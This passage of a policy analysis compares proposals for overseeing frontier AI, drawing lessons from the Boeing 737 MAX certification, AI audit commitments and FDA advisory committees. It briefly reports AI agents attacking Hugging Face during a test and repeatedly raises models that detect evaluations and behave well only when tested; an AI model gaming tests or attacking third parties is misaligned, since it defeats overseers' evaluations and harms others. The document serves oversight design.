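| Who decides | European Commission | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary |
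| What stops a model | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | A finding that it is dangerous | Lack of approval | A judgement that it is unacceptably dangerous |
| Evaluators inside companies | No | None reported | None reported | Yes |

The entries on what stops a model matter most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be for alignment. Under the EU's law a doubtful model stays on sale until the Commission can justify acting, whereas a licensing system keeps it off the market until the developer satisfies the regulator. Since no test can prove that a model is aligned, a licensing office would have to decide how much imperfect evidence is enough. It would approve nothing if it required proof, but if it accepted clean test results it might approve a model that had detected that it was being tested. The published accounts of MONITOR do not explain how it would resolve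 this.

The SAFE draft goes furthest in letting officials see the evidence for themselves. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and again before release. The timing is important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a check just before public release would have come too late. Evaluators on site could also see training records and small incidents that never reach a published safety document. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published in September, also calls for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, though MONITOR relies on independent verifiers instead.

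The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre require AI companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028. But the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, before the government had the staff to advise on using it.

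### The case for and against a new agency

Supporters of a new regulator want one body to have both expertise and authority. The hurried shutdown of Anthropic's models in June is good evidence for their view, because a regulator with permanent technical staff and a duty to give reasons would have been better placed to check the evidence first. AISI's loss of early access in September is similar evidence that access should be a legal right rather than depend on goodwill.

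Legal power without enough staff would not help much, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier federal blueprint, points out that a check before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An agency that cannot evaluate a model in time must either delay it for no good reason or let it through. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticises the July bill for creating the new under secretary in a single line of the definitions, then giving that official 180 days to write all the main rules. A regulator short of time and people will tend to borrow its rules from the companies, because they already have drafts.

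Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire the specialists it needs if it pays them well and relaxes its hiring rules. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from scratch. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per specialist, ten evaluators in each of five companies would cost $17.5 million, before any spending on computing. That is more than the testing centre's whole $10 million appropriation but very little for a government, so money is a weak objection in principle, though Congress would have to approve it. Security clearances and competition from the laboratories would be harder to deal with.

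Regulatory capture, in which a public body's judgement shifts towards the interests of the industry it oversees, is a more serious worry. The industry is already trying to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bills that followed were stronger, so this attempt seems to have failed. But critics saw the text only because it leaked, and an agency's daily contacts with companies are much less visible than a bill.

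The current system is also open to industry influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies select. That is a little too strong, since AISI and the American centre run their own tests. FRONTIER and MONITOR would make independent verifiers central to the law. Whether this reduces the companies' influence depends on who chooses and pays the verifiers. The evaluators in the SAFE draft would work for the government, but after a year in a company's offices they might come to share its outlook. Moving them between companies would reduce this risk, but they would know each model less well.

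Critics also fear that a regulator would turn immature science into fixed rules. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Freedman prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes. The EU's experience partly supports the criticism, because its law still starts from a threshold for the computing used in training, which is easy to measure but does not show whether a model deceives its operators. But the Commission can change that threshold without a new Act, and the detailed methods are in the code of practice, which is easier to revise than the law. A competitive market might adapt faster, but verifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and nobody can yet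 hold them accountable for catastrophes that have not happened.

Liability could make up for some of what regulators do not know, because a court can make a developer pay for an accident without having to predict it. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harms the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but found that the blueprint did not set the legal standard. Liability is less useful against the worst dangers, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

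A new agency would also give politicians more power over AI companies, and none of the three proposals clearly separates the technical finding from the political decision. The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary block a release, and a commerce secretary signed the June letter to Anthropic. In the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary would also have appointed the under secretary who wrote the rules and licensed the verifiers. The Atlantic Council's idea of a written finding that Congress also sees would help, because the secretary could not then overrule the evaluators without Congress knowing.

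## Checks delegated to companies and auditors: the Boeing 737 MAX and AI audits

A regulator that cannot examine everything itself can let a manufacturer's own staff check compliance on its behalf. The United States has relied on this practice, called delegated certification, for decades to approve aircraft. Its worst failure was the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. American AI policy now relies on a similar arrangement, in which companies monitor their own models and hire the outsiders who review that work.

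### Why regulators delegate

The engineers who design an aircraft know it better than any inspector, and there are far more of them. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work delegated by the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

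In principle, delegation lets the regulator's few specialists concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. But the regulator learns what is new or dangerous largely from the manufacturer.

The system had a good record before the MAX. Accidents on US passenger airlines killed one passenger between March 2009 and the end of 2018. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported that even after the crashes, the FAA maintained that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs".

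### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates checks through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Under it, Boeing runs a unit of "authorized representatives", who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the company and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing chose the representatives, and they answered to Boeing managers.

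In its preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) called the resulting conflicts of interest "inherent". Representatives who delayed a design to protect the public could annoy the people who set their pay. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied reported potential undue pressure.

The FAA kept much of the MAX's certification at first, then delegated more of it to Boeing over time. By late 2016, Boeing's unit was responsible for most of it, including the safety assessment of new flight-control software.

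### How MCAS passed certification

The MAX is an updated version of the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967. Its engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward, so they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down.

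Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessor so that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and training.

The first version of MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when one sensor showed a steep angle and another showed strong acceleration, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed handling problems at low speed too, Boeing dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it. A single faulty angle sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly during an ordinary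 climb after take-off.

Whether that was acceptable depended on how Boeing rated the danger. Aviation rules sort failures by their effect and allow worse ones less often:

| Rating | How often it may happen | In a fleet that flies a million hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 flight hours | 10 times a year |
| Hazardous | Once in 10 million flight hours | Once in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Once in a billion flight hours | Once in 1,000 years |

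Aircraft certification rules forbid designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. This rating allowed a design that relied on one sensor to pass.

Boeing had reason to doubt this assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the authorized representatives knew of the result, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also found that Boeing's simulator tests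 had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the many cockpit warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

According to the transportation department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change that made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents that explained the change. Also in 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training, though a jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

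### Two crashes and a late correction

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond if the tail stabilizer moved on its own. In December, its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem was not fixed, but the agency let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a very similar way and killed 157 people. The United States grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union did, and let it fly again in November 2020.

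Delegation alone does not explain this second failure, because by December 2018 the FAA had its own estimate of the danger. FAA managers also set aside warnings from their technical staff in other cases, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In one dispute, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but managers sided with Boeing. Hiring more engineers would not have helped if managers could override them without giving a public reason.

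The House committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient" oversight, which it attributed to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff alone wrote the report, but the inspector general and the accident investigators confirmed many of the same facts. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," Good Morning America reported.

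### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but strengthened the FAA's link to the representatives. The agency now approves each new representative individually and assigns them FAA advisers they can contact directly. A company that interferes with the representatives' work faces civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

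These provisions respond directly to what went wrong with MCAS, but they did not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities to retaliate against representatives. Some opportunities remained, because managers could still influence representatives' pay and furlough ranking.

The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. In 2019 it took over the final inspection of each new MAX, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It tightened oversight further after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years, and that September it let the company issue final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, in alternate weeks.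 This lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own, but it would not reveal a flaw like MCAS, which was part of the approved design.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page text. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess it. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

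The Accord is broader than the classified review at the NSA, since it mentions alignment explicitly and covers training as well as release. But it is voluntary, and Trump called it only "morally binding". He also gave reporters the usual reason for delegating, which is that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for someone from outside to "get into these models" (Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* has his fuller remarks). He has a point about the government as it is now, because the Commerce Department's testing centre is so short of staff.

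The original text had no dates. In December the White House published a timetable that the six companies had accepted, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
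| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Each company is writing its own standards, due in January, and its auditor will measure it against them. The auditor may start work before those standards exist and has no deadline for finishing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the Accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

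An internal safety team helps only if managers listen to it. Boeing managers dismissed or inadequately addressed employees' concerns about MCAS, according to AirInsight (2020). Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had similarly ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Accord's board committee could give safety staff a way around their managers, but only if the staff could reach the committee directly and the directors understood what they heard.

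### Who chooses the auditor

The Accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise to the White House by hiring a firm that helped design its safety controls to audit them, an example Desai (2026) gives in *Schellman CEO*. It could also do so by hiring an auditor that accepts a scope too narrow to cover the largest risks, and customers might still read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

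Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, and rules on qualifications would probably suit established firms like it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by an auditor with the same interest, warns that careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly. The warning is still plausible, because if a developer can choose among auditors and the public cannot tell good audits from bad ones, the cheapest and most lenient firm has an advantage. Some of the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023 called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that nobody had said who would do the auditing.

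Illinois has gone further than the federal government. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, which should make it harder for a developer to limit an audit to harmless questions.

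But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. The attorney general's office would also need its own specialists to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It may support audits, or it may be confident that this version would not be burdensome.

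DeFazio's complaint about the MAX could apply here too. The act requires each large developer to write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor might confirm that a company had fully followed its framework even though the framework missed an important risk. Compliance audits are still useful because companies sometimes break their own rules, but ministers should not treat a clean audit as a finding that the model is safe.

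### Separating auditors from company money

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. Developers would pay fees into a common fund. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, assign one to each audit and oversee its work. An auditor would then have no reason to please a developer to get hired again. The model resembles financial auditing in the United States, where a board under government oversight supervises the firms that audit public companies. Those companies, however, still choose their own auditors.

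Good evidence for the idea comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system on some of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

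The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and smoke is much easier to remeasure than a model's intentions. Still, a clearinghouse could have a second firm repeat a sample of AI audits without knowing the first results. If the two firms often disagreed, the government would at least learn that a single audit deserves little weight.

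The fees are the weak part of the plan because they are optional. A developer that expected a bad report could decline to join or leave. Congress could prevent this by making membership compulsory, or by requiring it of any company that sells AI to the government. The clearinghouse also cannot increase the number of qualified auditors. Many of the people who could audit a frontier model have worked for one of the few companies that build them, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would leave few auditors to assign.

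### Federally funded research centres

Another proposal would avoid company money by using a federally funded research and development centre, a private or university-run organisation that works for a government agency under a long-term contract. The government pays for the centre, but the centre can hire without following federal personnel rules. The California Institute of Technology runs one such centre, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for NASA.

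Liu's plan, published by the Federation of American Scientists, would use existing centres as independent assessors in the classified review. These include the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which would limit the delay. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

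These centres are independent of the AI companies but not of the defence department. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list, so that centre would be reviewing the work of the agency that pays for it. A centre with a sponsor elsewhere in government would be a better choice to check the NSA, which both sets the standard and judges models by it.

The Commerce Department could sponsor a centre of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that this would ease the staff shortage. A new PhD at an AI company often earns twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and a senior researcher five times the cap or more. A laboratory could pay more than the civil service and let researchers publish freely, which many cannot do in industry. A pilot with dozens of researchers would cost a few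 tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

Such a laboratory seems the best of these remedies for alignment, because judging whether a model is aligned takes years of research as well as audits. But recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, so one announced in January 2027 might open in mid-2028, several generations of models later. The proposal acknowledges that such centres have suffered from expanding missions, micromanagement by the sponsor and opaque contract renewals. The proposed laboratory would both look for security risks and help American companies export AI. A finding that hurt exports would test its independence from the Commerce Department, which would control its budget.

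### Where the aviation comparison fails

The FAA and Boeing had an agreed scale of danger, numerical limits for each level and decades of accident reports. Boeing could still misuse this system, but investigators could later show that it had rated MCAS "major" when the evidence pointed to a more serious hazard. AI alignment has no equivalent limits. Nobody can say how many hours of use should pass between serious deceptions by a model, or measure that rate reliably if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. An AI auditor who wanted to approve a dangerous model would therefore seldom have to break a clear rule.

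AI models also change faster than aircraft. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012 and received approval in 2017. AI developers release new models every few months, so an annual audit may describe a model that customers no longer use. AI auditors' task is easier in one respect, because they can copy a model and run it in thousands of situations at once, including dangerous ones, without risking a crew.

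Auditors can also answer some useful questions without a settled theory of alignment. They can check whether the company released the same version it tested, which would have been a revealing check on MCAS after 2016. They can compare the company's internal incident reports with what it told the government, and find out whether managers overruled safety staff and what reasons they gave. To do this, auditors need the company's records and must be able to report their findings to someone outside the company.

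## Expert committees that vote: the US drug regulator's advisers

An auditor hired by an AI developer has an incentive to please that developer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, instead appoints its own panels of outside experts, has them question the company in public, and asks them to vote. The FDA still makes the decision, but the public can see when it goes against the panel's advice.

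### From appointment to vote

Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA had 18 committees for human drugs, each covering a field such as cancer or pain relief. The agency appoints the members, mostly academic doctors and scientists, for up to four years, and can add temporary voting members who know a particular disease. Committees also include patient and consumer representatives. An industry representative joins the discussion but normally has no vote.

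Before each meeting, members report any financial interests that the decision could affect. The FDA can exclude a member with a conflict or grant a waiver, which it publishes. The company and the FDA's reviewers then usually write separate briefing papers. The reviewers can check the company's analysis by redoing the statistics, because the agency normally receives the data on individual patients. AISI has no comparable access and does not learn how companies train their models.

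The law requires nearly all of these meetings to be public. The company and the reviewers present their cases, members question both, and anyone can ask to speak. The committee then discusses questions written by the FDA. A typical one is whether a drug's benefit outweighs its risk, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). Members vote simultaneously, so nobody can follow a respected colleague, and then each explains their vote for the record. The meetings can also reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential, according to Daval, Teng and colleagues' *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023).

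The members of the public who speak at committee meetings are unrepresentative of the public as a whole. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* found that 43% of these speakers at 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 reported a conflict of interest. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found that speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour.

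### How often the agency follows the vote

Daval and colleagues went through the minutes of all 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and compared the votes with what the FDA did next. More than half the meetings voted on whether to approve a new drug. The results for those votes depend a good deal on how long one waits:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed within a year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
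|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column leaves out eight early votes because the advisers later voted again on the same drug. The FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had opposed in their last vote. The median delay between the vote and these approvals was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a vote in favour. Companies often had time to produce new evidence, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that officials overruled the committee. But the FDA rarely called the advisers back to review that evidence.

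An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, on devices as well as drugs. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more cautious than the committee. Daval and colleagues' data show a similar pattern over the same waiting time. A year after the votes they studied, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that committees supported and had approved 8 that committees opposed, so 73% of the disagreements were on the cautious side. By November 2022, only 5 of the supported drugs remained unapproved and 20 of the opposed drugs had been approved, which is why the two studies seem to show opposite tendencies.

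Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was split. This is a sensible way to use a vote, because a 6 to 5 result is mainly a sign that the question is hard, while an official who disagrees with an 11 to 0 result ought to think again. British scientific committees usually give their advice without a vote, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how divided the members were.

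### Agreement is not accuracy

A high rate of agreement could mean that the advisers persuade the FDA, but Daval and colleagues give two other possible explanations. Advisers may be good at predicting what the agency would do anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. In either case the vote would add little. Even if the advisers do persuade the officials, both could be wrong about the drug.

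A better test would compare votes with what happened to patients, but it is hard to do fairly. A committee may have judged a drug well even if the drug later needed a safety warning, which is often the right response to a side effect too rare to appear in a trial. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% of 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 had a safety problem after approval, over a median follow-up of almost 12 years. Only three of the 123 problems led to a withdrawal, and the rest led to prominent label warnings or safety notices.

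The FDA also sends its committees the harder cases. The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA* describes a study by Susan Moffitt of approvals from 1986 to 2009, which found that innovative drugs with uncertain effects were much more likely to go to a committee. If those drugs later cause more trouble than the rest, that is weak evidence that the committees judged badly. Rejected drugs are a further problem, because a drug that nobody sells produces no record of the harm it would have done or the lives it would have saved. Any record of decisions about AI models would have the same gap, because a government would learn almost nothing about the models it stopped.

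### Do financial ties change votes?

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

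To put the odds in percentages, suppose that members without ties vote for the company 60% of the time. A member with a tie only to that company would then do so about 69% of the time, and a member of its advisory board about 88%. Part of this difference may arise because a company is likely to invite experts who already think well of its drugs. Two smaller studies had found no significant link between ties and votes, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory* (2014).

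Advisers' ties to drug companies have probably changed the outcome of at least one important meeting. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In February 2005 a panel of 32 advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return and 17 to 13 that a similar drug, Bextra, could stay on sale. The New York Times found that ten of the advisers had recently consulted for the makers of such drugs, and that they had voted 9 to 1 in favor of each drug. Without their votes, both results would have been reversed. Two months later the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra anyway, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

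Such cases seem to be unusual. RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* summarises work by Joseph Golec and James Cooper, who concluded that conflicts might change individual votes but rarely changed a committee's result. Excluding everyone with a conflict also has drawbacks. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Riskind (2019) studied a law that came close to doing this. Members' average expertise fell sharply, and committees became more likely to vote for approval, which nobody had intended.

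This matters for AI because so many specialists have worked for a frontier developer. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a government should worry most about a tie to one company, such as shares in it or a seat on its advisory board, when that company's model is being judged. Someone who has consulted for three rival developers may be a safer choice, but could still share the whole industry's assumptions, which a study of votes on one company's drug would not detect.

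### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis had predicted they would fail. When the company analysed a fuller set of data, one trial showed that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other, with the same design, showed no benefit. Biogen then applied for approval.

The FDA departed from its usual practice by writing the committee's briefing paper jointly with Biogen. The agency's clinical reviewers were enthusiastic about the successful trial, but its statistician thought the evidence inadequate. In November 2020 the FDA asked the advisers whether it was reasonable, given everything they had seen, to treat that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voted no and one was uncertain.

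The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets a drug qualify by changing something that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab qualified by removing amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that are typical of Alzheimer's. Officials had told the advisers the previous November that the agency was not treating plaque removal as a predictor of benefit, so the committee never voted on the reason the drug was approved.

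Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, told The New York Times that it might be the worst approval decision he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022). Kesselheim also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, though its counts come from public records. The resignations did not change the decision. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did more to limit the drug's use when it decided in 2022 to pay only for patients in clinical trials.

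Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024, saying that it wanted to put its money into other drugs and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. It also ended the trial that the FDA had required to confirm a benefit, so there will probably never be a clear answer about whether the drug worked. Another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, did slow decline in a large trial, and a committee supported it 6 to 0 in 2023. That makes the FDA's reasoning about plaques look better than it did in 2021. It does not make the aducanumab trials more convincing, and about a third of patients on the high dose in those trials had brain swelling, mostly without symptoms. The aducanumab committee's judgment that the evidence was not good enough still looks right.

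An AI regulator could bypass its advisers in the same way without contradicting them. It might ask a panel whether a model's alignment tests are convincing, receive a clear no, and then approve the model's release because its outer safeguards are strong. The safeguards might be a good reason, but the panel should have a chance to vote on them.

### When a vote improves accuracy

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the case for majority voting in 1785. Suppose each of 11 members has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 11. Adding this up for k = 6 to 11 gives the chance that the majority is right, which is about 75%. With 51 members it would be about 93%.

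By the same calculation, a committee whose members are usually wrong does worse than its individual members. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, so asking one member at random would be better.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because the members of an FDA committee all read the same trials and briefing papers. Suppose the evidence points the right way in five cases out of eight. When it does, each member has a 90% chance of being right, and when it misleads, only 10%. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall (5/8 × 90% + 3/8 × 10%). But because the members tend to be right or wrong together, the majority of 11 is right only about 62.5% of the time. A committee of a thousand would do no better, because the same evidence would mislead it.

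AI experts would be in this position if they all relied on a developer's own tests. If a model recognised a test and behaved well because of it, every expert who read the result would be misled in the same way, and a unanimous vote would mean very little. Adding members would not help much. Giving them different evidence would be more useful. Some could examine training records and internal incidents, for example, while others run tests that the developer has not seen. Members could also record their opinions before they meet, since discussion corrects misreadings but also makes people's errors more alike.

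### Who decides whether to ask

The FDA has been consulting its advisers less often. Drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The agency may have become choosier about which drugs need a meeting, because meetings take a lot of work. But in 2021 it authorised a third dose of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for the general population without going back to the committee that had declined to endorse this a few months earlier.

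Some FDA leaders have disliked the votes. In 2023 Robert Califf, then its commissioner, said that the committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes" and that full-time civil servants should decide whether to approve a drug, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre for part of 2025, went further and called meetings on individual drugs "redundant". Califf was right about who should decide, but that is a weak argument against a vote that isn't binding. The vote on aducanumab also made it easier for the public to see how far the FDA had departed from its advisers.

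The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees Toolkit* (2024) proposes that a committee should vote whenever it reviews a medical product. A report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government recommends that the agency be consistent about which issues it sends to a committee and word its questions reliably. Under both proposals, officials could still reject the advice, but it would be harder for them to avoid hearing it. The EU's scientific panel on AI has an advantage here because it can vote to send an alert without waiting for a question.

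### Replacing the whole panel

All of this assumes that the people who appoint the experts want expert advice. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices shows what can happen when that is in doubt. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), not the FDA, on which vaccines Americans should have and when. Its members used to join in rotation. Scientific and medical organisations nominated candidates and officials vetted them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* (2026).

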